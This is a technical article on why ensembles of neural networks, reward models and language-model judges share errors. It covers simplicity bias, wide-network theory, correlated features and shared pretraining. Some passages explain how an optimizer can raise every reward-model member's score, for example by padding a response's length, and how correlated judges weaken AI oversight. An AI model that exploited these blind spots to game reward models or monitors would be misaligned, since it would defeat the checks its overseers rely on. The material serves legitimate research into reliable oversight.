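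A ReLU network with a few numerical inputs, such as temperature or length, will probably extrapolate in a straight line when a search pushes those inputs beyond their usual range. Drift towards a constant is more likely for images and texts that stay about the same size but contain unfamiliar patterns. This is only a rule of thumb, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict exactly when the drift will occur. Someone with a trained ensemble can check which occurs by plotting its predictions along a path from the training data to the input of interest.

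### The same simple feature

Members can also use the same parts of the input. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which each of several features predicted the label perfectly by itself. In one dataset, each input was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the class, but required four thresholds because the classes alternated across five bands.

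A network could have used all 50 numbers, but the trained networks used only the first. Scrambling the other 49 did not change the predictions, while scrambling the first reduced performance to chance. Networks trained without the first number reached 100% accuracy, so the banded numbers were not too hard to learn.

The team repeated the test with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though a network can reach about 95% accuracy using the vehicles alone. If an ensemble were trained on these pictures and then given a 1 above a car, all its members would confidently predict the truck class.

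Shah and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified case, in which the label depends on one linear and one three-band feature and the remaining inputs are noise. It seems to happen because the initial weights are small, so early updates mostly follow the correlation between each input number and the label. The linear feature correlates strongly with the label, but the banded feature has no correlation with it, because one class occupies the middle band and the other lies on both sides, where the contributions to the correlation cancel. The network soon fits the data using the linear feature, which leaves too little error to drive learning of the banded one, and this process depends little on the random seed.

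Networks can prefer the simple feature even when it is less predictive. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy while every complex feature allowed 100%, yet networks trained on all the features still reached only about 95% on test data. Shah and colleagues found that averaging independently trained networks in an ensemble helped somewhat, but the ensemble's output still did not depend on any complex feature.

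These datasets are artificial and separate simple features from complex ones unusually cleanly. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found a related effect with real photographs, in which networks depended on only a few combinations of the input values. When the simplest useful feature is an accident of the dataset, such as a typical background, every member of the ensemble is likely to learn it.

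Members also learn in a similar order. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. At every stage of training, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong on most images. If the copies had made their mistakes independently, most images would have fallen somewhere in between. The researchers also scored each image by how early the networks learned it, and the scores from two separate groups of 13 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The copies also tended to choose the same wrong labels.

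The common order seems to come from the combination of neural networks and natural data. Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset without it, but networks that memorized randomly assigned labels learned them in unrelated orders, as did networks that separated two heavily overlapping clouds of points. The images alone do not determine the order, because a different learning method, which combined many linear classifiers, learned them in an order that correlated only weakly (0.35) with the networks' order.

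One of their results supports the use of ensembles. They also gave the 27 networks images of random noise, artificially generated images and photographs of rooms. Agreement was always above chance but fell as the images became less like the training photographs, so disagreement helped to distinguish one kind of image from another. However, most of these images belonged to none of the classes the networks were trained on, so the test could not show whether disagreement increases with error.

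### The limit of very wide networks

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate exactly which part of a prediction the ensemble members share when the networks are extremely wide. The calculation uses the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the prediction at input x. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random weights and changes during training. As the width goes to infinity, it becomes a fixed function that depends only on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights.

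Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels and f₀ the function that the network computes before training. Training on squared error has to remove the initial errors Y − f₀(X). The kernel determines how these corrections carry over to a new input x, through a row of weights with one entry per training example:

w(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

The fully trained network then predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + w(x)[Y − f₀(X)] = w(x)Y + [f₀(x) − w(x)f₀(X)]

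The term w(x)Y is the same for every seed. The last bracket depends on the seed, because f₀ does. Before training, the outputs of a very wide network follow a normal distribution with mean zero and some covariance K, so across seeds

mean of f(x) = w(x)Y

variance of f(x) = K(x, x) − 2w(x)K(X, x) + w(x)K(X, X)w(x)ᵀ

The variance does not depend on the labels Y, so disagreement between the networks contains no information about their shared error at x, which is w(x)Y minus the true value.

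With a single training example, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose w(x) = 0.5, and K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.6 between x and the training input. The variance at x is 1 − 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.65. If the training label is 4, the members predict 2 on average, and if it is 40, they predict 20. The variance is 0.65 in both cases, whatever the true value at x. At the training input, w and K are all 1, so the variance is zero.

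In this limit, disagreement measures how far an input is from the training inputs, and the architecture determines how that distance is measured. This can be useful because errors often grow with distance, but the disagreement doesn't depend on the training outputs. Suppose one ensemble learns from points on a straight line and another from points on the curve x − x²/4, at the same values of x. At x = 4, the members of each ensemble would disagree with one another by exactly the same amount, even if the first ensemble was almost right and the second was far off.

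In the wide limit, the members all fit the data, but as Lee and colleagues point out, their distribution is generally not what Bayesian reasoning would give for any prior beliefs about the function. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) corrects this by adding a fixed random function to each member, and proves that the corrected ensemble makes more cautious predictions than a standard one. The corrected variance does not depend on the labels either, so even a properly Bayesian ensemble can fail to reveal that its assumptions are wrong.

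The theory describes training on squared error and assumes that the kernel stays fixed. The kernel of a real network changes as the network learns new features, and the labels can then influence how much the networks disagree. Lee and colleagues found that the theory described networks of practical size well, but they also cite the objection that it may be too simple for realistic networks.

### Do larger members agree more?

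*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, by Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), gives another view of what disagreement measures. They study a simple stand-in for a neural network, a random-feature model, whose hidden units keep their random initial weights while training changes only the output weights. Each model has more units than there are training examples and fits the examples exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, h∞. The variance among the members is therefore

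Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

Disagreement between ensemble members measures how much we should expect a member's prediction to change if it were infinitely wide. If the infinitely wide model is wrong on an input, low disagreement on that input shows only that the members' predictions are close to the same wrong answer.

In the special case where the features follow normal distributions, with D units and N training examples, the variance is

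r²(x) ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

In this formula, r²(x) grows as x moves away from the training inputs, and ‖h∞‖² is larger for a more complicated fitted function. The labels affect disagreement only through ‖h∞‖², which multiplies it by the same factor at every input, so they cannot help show which predictions are wrong. With more realistic features, even the dependence on distance becomes less reliable. For ReLU features with N = 6 and D = 200, Dern and colleagues found that disagreement followed a clearly different pattern from r²(x).

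The formula also predicts that larger members agree more. With six training examples, going from 200 to 2,000 units cuts the variance to about a tenth. But in the limit that Lee and colleagues studied, some disagreement remains however wide the networks are. The results differ because the trainable weights of the random-feature models start at zero, so every member begins with the same flat function. The wide networks begin with different random functions, and some of that randomness survives training. If their outputs also started at zero, the seed-dependent bracket in their formula would vanish and all the members would be identical.

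Experiments with real networks give some support to the link between disagreement and size. Dern and colleagues cite Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single larger networks, for example four small image networks with one network four times as wide. The ensembles' predictions correlated strongly with those of the larger networks across individual inputs, for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

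Larger networks are often more accurate, and an ensemble remains informative if its disagreement shrinks along with its error. Lower disagreement is a problem only when the shared error does not shrink too. If wider members in the curve example had slopes half as far apart, the standard deviation at x = 4 would fall from 0.13 to 0.06, while the error would stay at 2.25.

### Different functions on familiar images

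The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), who asked in *Deep Ensembles* why random initialization alone works so well. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared networks trained from separate random starts with variations taken from a single training run, such as earlier snapshots or copies with slightly altered weights.

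Networks started from different random weights made much more varied predictions than networks derived from a single run, at the same level of accuracy. Networks from a single run could have quite different weights and still make nearly the same predictions. Separate starts kept their advantage on distorted photographs, and it grew with the distortion. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 saw photographs of house numbers, the average divergence between members' predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separate starts and 0.153 for snapshots from a single run. The advantage was also larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks, which counts against the idea that larger members must become nearly identical. Differences in initial weights added more variety than differences in the order of the training examples.

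These experiments are seven years old and used small networks, but their explanation is still current. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude in their 2026 survey that methods whose members reach several distinct solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

Fort and colleagues and Hacohen and colleagues seem to contradict each other, one team finding that separately started networks differ and the other that they are remarkably alike. The difference lies mainly in the comparison. Separately started networks vary a lot compared with snapshots from one run, but not compared with classifiers that make independent errors. Fort and colleagues calculated this second standard too. If two classifiers have accuracy a, choose among C classes and make independent errors, they should give different answers on a share of images equal to

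2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first term covers images that exactly one of the two networks gets right, and the second covers images on which they make different mistakes. With 90% accuracy and ten classes, the formula gives 18.9% disagreement. The actual networks disagreed less than this, even when they started from different random weights. Members of an ensemble therefore share some errors even on familiar images.

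Even if ensemble members disagreed more on familiar images, they would not necessarily disagree far from the training data. Near the training data, members often disagree about borderline cases, such as a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog, because a small difference between their functions can change the answer. Farther away, they may all be wrong because their functions all lack the same thing, like the bend in the curve example. Two networks can differ on thousands of test photographs and still both rely on the digit when a picture shows a digit and a vehicle.

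In the house-number test, the members disagreed about unfamiliar images, as one would hope. But a house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so there was no correct answer to compare the disagreement with. In the 2026 study of graph networks mentioned earlier, the inputs did have correct answers, and the members kept agreeing as their errors grew. Starting from different random weights can evidently produce useful disagreement in one setting and very little in another.

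Neither study let an optimizer choose the inputs. Shah and colleagues came closer by searching for one small change that would ruin a network's predictions on nearly every input. The changes they found acted almost entirely on the simplest feature, and a change found with one network also worked well on others. If all the members of an ensemble rely on the same feature, a search that raises one member's score by exploiting that feature is likely to raise the others' scores too.

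## Do members with different architectures still fail together if they learned from the same data?

Members with different architectures often still fail together if they learned from the same data. Copies of one network all extrapolate alike, so an ensemble might instead combine a ReLU network, a radial basis function network and a set of decision trees, which follow quite different rules away from the training examples. But all of them learn to reproduce the same labels on the same examples. If the examples leave out something that matters, or the labels are consistently wrong, changing the architecture does not supply the missing information or correct the labels.

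This can happen in several ways. Two features may occur together in every example, so nothing in the data shows which one matters. The people who wrote the labels may share a bias. Or the examples may all come from a narrower range of conditions than the model's users care about.

### Two features that always go together

Suppose every response in a training set has a quality q and a length ℓ, and the two numbers are equal in every example, perhaps because the better writers also wrote more. The target is quality. A linear model predicts

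f = w₁q + w₂ℓ

Since q = ℓ throughout the training data, the prediction there is (w₁ + w₂)q, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The correct weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 0), but (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit just as well.

Gradient descent settles this in a predictable way. With squared error, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input that it multiplies. The two inputs are equal, so both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays what it was at the start. If the weights start at a₁ and a₂, they end at

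w₁ = 0.5 + (a₁ − a₂)/2

w₂ = 0.5 − (a₁ − a₂)/2

Small random starting weights therefore give every member final weights close to 0.5 and 0.5. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.07, the final weight on length has a standard deviation of 0.05.

Suppose someone pads a response with 10 extra units of length without improving it. Each member's score rises by 10w₂, which is about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across members. True quality does not rise, so the error is ten times the disagreement. With five members, the lowest score still rises by about 4.4. A penalty based on the standard deviation would have to subtract more than ten standard deviations before padding stopped raising the penalized score.

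Common variations on the training method don't help much. A small penalty on the squared weights pulls both weights to exactly 0.5 in every member, which removes the little disagreement there was. The choice of units when preparing the data also shifts all the members together. If the dataset records length in units half as large, so that its numbers are twice those for quality, members that start near zero end with weights of about 0.2 for quality and 0.4 for length. Length then accounts for four fifths of every score in every member.

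A different learning method can help in this example. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, and here quality and length work equally well. If each tree broke the tie at random, some trees would split only on quality and others only on length, and they would disagree strongly about the padded response. Such ties are rare in real data. Length is much easier to compute from a text than quality, so most learning methods would probably end up using length.

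A single well-chosen example would also solve the problem. A response with quality 3, length 5 and label 3 gives 3w₁ + 5w₂ = 3, which combined with w₁ + w₂ = 1 leaves only the correct weights. Biased labels are harder to fix. If the raters give an extra half point to any response that sounds confident, the function that best fits their labels includes that half point. Larger networks, longer training and more labels from the same raters all bring the members closer to that function. The members therefore agree more, and a test on held-out labels from the same raters doesn't reveal the bias.

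### Why resampling does not repair the data

Bagging varies the data as well as the seed by training each member on its own random resample, but it adds no disagreement in the two-feature case. Length equals quality for every response in every resample, so the final weights depend only on the starting weights, whichever examples the resample contains. Bagging also doesn't remove label bias, because each resample contains the bias at about its original strength.

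Resampling can make members disagree if a few examples break the pattern. Suppose one response in 1,000 is long but poor. A resample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of missing it. Given enough training, the members trained on it learn to ignore length, while the others keep their weight of 0.5 on length, so the ensemble disagrees about padded responses. But an ensemble trained on the full dataset would have got them right.

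Jain and Bates measured how much variation resampling adds. For three of their four tasks, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted versions of the dataset, and for ImageNet they trained ten networks on each of ten versions. The uncertainty due to the sample, as a share of the uncertainty due to the seed, was 11% for CIFAR-10 photographs, 30% for ImageNet, 37% for news articles and 66% for a set of only 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the full data, captured between 84% and 98% of the uncertainty due to the seed.

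Jain and Bates conclude from this that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. This makes sense for the quantity they measured, how much predictions vary when training is repeated. In the two-feature case, the predictions hardly vary, and a larger ensemble would still be wrong by 5. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their theory's assumptions can be unrealistic for deep networks. The two-feature case violates one of them, because no amount of data in which length equals quality would identify the correct weights.

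A more drastic step is to give each model entirely separate examples. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this using data on German loans and the US census. Each group of models predicted several things about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models in a group either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from its own. The researchers then divided the number of people whom every model got wrong by the number they would expect if the models failed independently.

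Across four types of model, including logistic regression and small neural networks, training on the same examples generally led to more joint failures than training on separate samples, even though average error rates were almost identical. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. This is expected, because samples from one population share its typical patterns, and the chance differences between them matter less when the samples are large. If length correlates with quality in the whole population, for example, using separate samples will not remove that correlation.

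### A region that the data leave out

In one case from materials science, a gap in the data misled models of different designs. An interatomic potential is a surrogate that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. It replaces a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation, which serves as the true score. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three potentials that cover the whole periodic table: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. They differ in design and range from about 230,000 to 4.7 million parameters.

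CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 learned from the same 1.58 million structures, and M3GNet learned from a smaller set from the same database. Most of these structures come from simulations in which a crystal settles into its lowest-energy arrangement, so the atoms are close to their resting positions and the forces on them are small.

Deng and colleagues then tested the potentials on arrangements away from equilibrium, such as crystal surfaces, crystals with missing atoms and ions moving between sites. All three potentials usually predicted energies and forces that were too low, an error known as softening because the simulated material gives way too easily. The highest predicted vibration frequency was too low in more than 90% of 229 compounds. The broadest test used ten high-energy arrangements of each of 1,000 compounds outside the training data. All three potentials predicted forces that were too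 weak overall for more than 90% of these compounds.

Deng and colleagues also calculated the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross along 470 paths through various crystals. Most of the models' predictions were too low, and the average error ranged from 0.30 electronvolts for the best model to 0.49 for the worst. At room temperature, a barrier that is 0.3 electronvolts too low makes an ion appear to jump about 100,000 times too often. Averaging the three models would still give a barrier that is too low, and the spread would measure only how much the three underestimates differ.

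Deng and colleagues multiplied all of CHGNet's predictions for a lithium compound by a constant, which they found using the quantum-mechanical forces in a single high-energy arrangement of its atoms. CHGNet's forces had been about 14% too weak overall, and the correction reduced this to less than 4%. However, this kind of correction removes only about 15% of the average force error across the 1,000 compounds. The rest of the error is more complicated, and the study does not show how much of it the three models share.

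Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to the lack of high-energy structures in the training data. As evidence, they cite GNoME, a Google DeepMind potential that softened markedly when trained on M3GNet's dataset and less, though still somewhat, when trained on 89 million structures. The design of the model matters too. MACE-MP-0, which has about 11 times as many parameters as CHGNet, softened less after training on the same data, but its error was still in the same direction.

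### Changing the data instead of the architecture

If shared data cause shared errors, members that learn from different data should disagree more. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) tested this with 82 image classifiers. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with other models of similar accuracy and counted the ImageNet photographs that only one model in each pair classified correctly. A higher count means the two models' errors overlap less.

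The count was lowest for networks that differed only in their random start, and it rose steadily through networks with different training settings, different architectures, and different training objectives. It was highest for models that had learned from different datasets. The gain from combining two models rose in the same order. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5% and ALIGN had 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. ALIGN had learned to match images with text from a separate collection. Even a much weaker model could help if its training was different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy raised a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.7%.

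The models' strengths also suggest that the training data mattered. CLIP, which had learned from images and text on the web, did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. A network with a different architecture but the same ImageNet training as ResNet-50 did not specialize this way. Still, the models trained on different data usually had a different training objective too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The test photographs were also ordinary ImageNet images, similar to those ResNet-50 was trained on.

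### Language models from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models from different companies make different mistakes. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to about 12,000 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to about 14,000. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

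On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on an average of 60% of the questions they both missed, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more than chance would predict. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

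When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. Two models of average accuracy from different companies still agreed on about 60% of their joint errors on HELM.

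Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own predicted probabilities. The expected agreement is the probability that they would give the same answer if they were right independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ is 0.28.

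Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each with others of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had a higher κ, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

Shared errors also affect the use of language models as judges, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but the small model had only 41% accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the test. The same judge marked 67% of a large Llama model's answers as right, and that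 model had 51% accuracy on the multiple-choice version.

### How much agreement comes from the questions

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting. Suppose that one wrong option attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time, well above the 33% expected if all three were equally tempting. These shared errors would still mislead a vote, but they may depend on the question's wording and might not appear in open-ended work.

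Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem because they make right answers look like shared errors, and they affect the best models most. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option test, and two models make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. If both know the right answer 60% of the time, they agree on 36% of the questions that both seem to get wrong, which is close to chance. If both know it 90% of the time, they agree on 73%, because most of their apparent joint errors are questions on which both are right and the key is wrong. In this example, the κ of Goel and colleagues would rise from 0.02 to 0.19. Mistakes in the key may therefore explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement in the real data, though neither study shows how much.

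Questions with numerical answers avoid the problem of tempting options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on Fermi estimates, rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers gave only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The models erred on the same questions and in the same direction. Errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families, and the paper states that the correlations do not identify the cause of the shared errors.

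### Nine judges worth about two

People who combine language models into a panel usually pick models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

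The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective ensemble size of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently in a simulation, the majority was right 94% of the time. In two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a user would need correct labels to know which judge was best.

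Better ways of counting the votes made little difference. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one. A method that accounted for the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

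Some of the correlation must come from items that are hard for every judge. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by sorting the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, which explained only 7% of the gap, while ten levels explained 13.5%. Even on the pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the effective size was only 2.67. But these levels measure difficulty for people, and pairs that people find easy can still be hard for language models.

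The kind of mistake the judges made is a stronger sign of a common tendency. Only 16.5% of the correct labels were "contradiction", but 51% of the confusions on pairs that all nine judges got wrong were incorrect answers of "contradiction". Difficulty alone would not make the judges favour one answer.

Kohli also estimated that panels of human annotators have an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the language models. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer is whatever most annotators chose, so any error that most of them share counts as correct. Kohli drew each simulated panel from the pooled labels, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. A panel of people with the same training could be less varied.

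### Does it help to choose different developers?

Three studies compared error correlations for models from the same developer and from different ones.

| Study and test | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
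| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Choosing different developers lowered the correlation in every case, but most of it remained. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the panel's effective size fell to 1.93. Part of that drop came from having seven judges instead of nine, but the best judges also tended to fail on the same items, which raised the average correlation to about 0.44.

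A lower correlation also does not guarantee fewer joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge from a language model's internal activations whether a claim was true. With their first method, both classifiers in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims if the models came from the same family and 8.9% if they came from different families. With the second method, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. The accuracy of the individual classifiers mattered more. The rate of joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, while the drop in correlation accounted for only about one percentage point. Replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one for variety can easily increase joint errors.

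### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Events settle forecasting questions, so their answers avoid the usual answer-key errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. After Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, the average correlation was almost the same.

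Chance in the outcomes can produce much of these correlations, just as a noisy outside judge can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose every event has a 20% probability, and two forecasters each flip their own coin to decide whether to say 0% or 40%. The shared outcome adds 0.16 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the coin flips add only 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

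Spiro's other numbers allow a rough correction for chance. The Metaculus community's combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, while the models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If all of the community's error was due to chance, chance alone would give the models an error correlation of roughly 0.5. The observed average of 0.77 is well above that, so the models probably do share errors. The correction is uncertain because the community may have had news that the models lacked. In that case, more of the models' error would be due to chance, given the information they had.

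All three models overestimated the probability of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is simpler and better evidence of a shared error. Random variation in the outcomes is unlikely to explain a gap this large over 568 questions. Averaging the three forecasts would leave most of the error.

### Whether shared data are the cause

Shared training data could plausibly explain these results, since the major developers all train on large parts of the public internet. But none of these language-model studies tested this directly by training otherwise identical models on different text. Spiro lists two other possible causes, similar architectures and similar methods of training on human feedback. Goel and colleagues also say that finding the reason for the trend would take further research. The models Spiro and Kohli tested are no longer the newest, but Chen's June 2026 tests included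 newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 models still failed together on some problems.

Spiro found one hint that the errors come from the training text. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, human forecasters were too confident of a yes on some topics but not others, and the models' errors followed nearly the same pattern (correlation 0.87). On technology questions, both people and models overestimated the probability of a yes by 25 percentage points. The models could have learned this optimism from what people wrote. However, the correlation is based on only five topics. It was −0.28 for questions resolved after the release, and the difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance.

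Another weakness of this evidence is that most of the benchmark questions are about school subjects, common reasoning tasks and public events, which plenty of text covers. Agreement on wrong answers to these questions does not show how models behave far from their training data, where the interatomic potentials failed.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It describes how four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, many of which are probably rare in training text. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 questions, or 5.7%. If the models had erred independently and equally often, and every question had been equally hard, each would have had to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many joint errors, which is hardly better than guessing. Some questions were surely harder than others, so the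 required error rate is lower. But a user who asked all four models one of those 172 questions would have received a unanimous answer, with no sign that it was wrong.

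## What does a shared pretrained base add?

Members that learn from the same data often start from the same weights too. Most reward models and many image classifiers begin as a pretrained network, or base, that has already been trained on a large collection of text or images. Developers usually replace the base's output layer with one that has random weights, then fine-tune the network, or train it further, on a much smaller dataset for the task. In a finetune ensemble, all members start from one base and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. In a pretrain ensemble, each member has its own base, pretrained from a different random seed.

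The shared error of a finetune ensemble has two parts:

c(x) = a(x) + b(x)

Here a(x) is the error that would remain after averaging over many bases, and b(x) is the error specific to the one base that the members share. In a pretrain ensemble, b(x) differs between members, so it shows up as disagreement and averaging reduces it.

Suppose a(x) and b(x) each have variance 0.4, the fine-tuning seed adds 0.2, and the three are uncorrelated. The error correlation between members is then 0.8 if all five share one base and 0.4 if each has its own. Single members are equally accurate in both cases, but the error variance of the mean is 0.84 with one base and 0.52 with five. The expected disagreement is 0.16 with one base and 0.48 with five. In practice, the size of b(x) depends on how much of the base's behaviour survives fine-tuning.

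### What fine-tuning leaves alone

Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If Δ is small, the fine-tuned network computes approximately

f(x) = f₀(x) + φ₀(x)·Δ

where f₀(x) is the output before fine-tuning, and φ₀(x) lists how fast that output changes with each weight. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of approximation for very wide networks trained from scratch, whose starting weights are random. Here the starting weights come from the base, so f₀ and φ₀ are the same in every member (leaving aside the new output layer for now), and only Δ differs.

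Gradient descent builds Δ out of the training examples. Each step moves the weights along some combination of the vectors φ₀(xᵢ), because those are the directions that change the outputs on the examples. The total change is therefore Δ = Σ αᵢφ₀(xᵢ) for some numbers αᵢ, and its effect on a new input x is

φ₀(x)·Δ = Σ αᵢ φ₀(x)·φ₀(xᵢ)

If φ₀(x) is perpendicular to φ₀(xᵢ) for every training example, the sum is zero. Every member then predicts f₀(x), just as the base did, whatever the labels were. (Optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, follow this rule only roughly.)

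If an input's features overlap only slightly with those of the fine-tuning examples, fine-tuning changes the members' predictions only slightly. Suppose all the fine-tuning examples have features (1, 0), and training raises the first weight by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across members. For an input with features (0.1, 1), the predictions rise by only 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the base was wrong by 3 on that input, the members are still wrong by about 3 and agree almost perfectly.

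If finetuning follows the theory of very wide networks, ensemble members that start from the same function and fit every example exactly under squared error would all make identical predictions. Any disagreement in a finetuned ensemble must therefore come from the new output layer, early stopping, differences in the data, or weight changes too large for the theory to apply.

### What a new output layer changes

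A reward model's score is w·h(x), where h(x) is the list of numbers the base computes to represent a text and w is the output layer's weights. Each member's w starts at different random values, so the members start as slightly different functions. If h(x) points in a direction that the fine-tuning data never used, fine-tuning leaves the random starting weights in that direction unchanged, and the members disagree. This disagreement is desirable in an ensemble, but it will be small if the starting weights are small.

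A random output layer cannot add information that the base's representation h(x) lacks. If the base represents a correct proof and a subtly flawed one with the same numbers, w·h(x) is the same for both, whatever the output weights w are. Fine-tuning the base can separate the two proofs only if something in the fine-tuning data pushes their representations apart.

The base also sets the scale of each feature, which can change how much every member relies on it. Recording length in different units had the same effect in the earlier example, where quality q and length ℓ were always equal in the training data. Suppose one base represents a response as (q, 2ℓ) and another as (2q, ℓ), and developers train only the output layers, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.07. Padding a response with 10 units of length, which doesn't change its quality, then raises its score by about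 8 with the first base and about 2 with the second. Among members that share a base, this increase has a standard deviation of only 0.6. An ensemble built on the first base would therefore have an error of about 8, with little disagreement between its members. Adding members from the second base would reveal a gap of about 6 between the two groups, but the average of an equal mix would still be too high by about 5.

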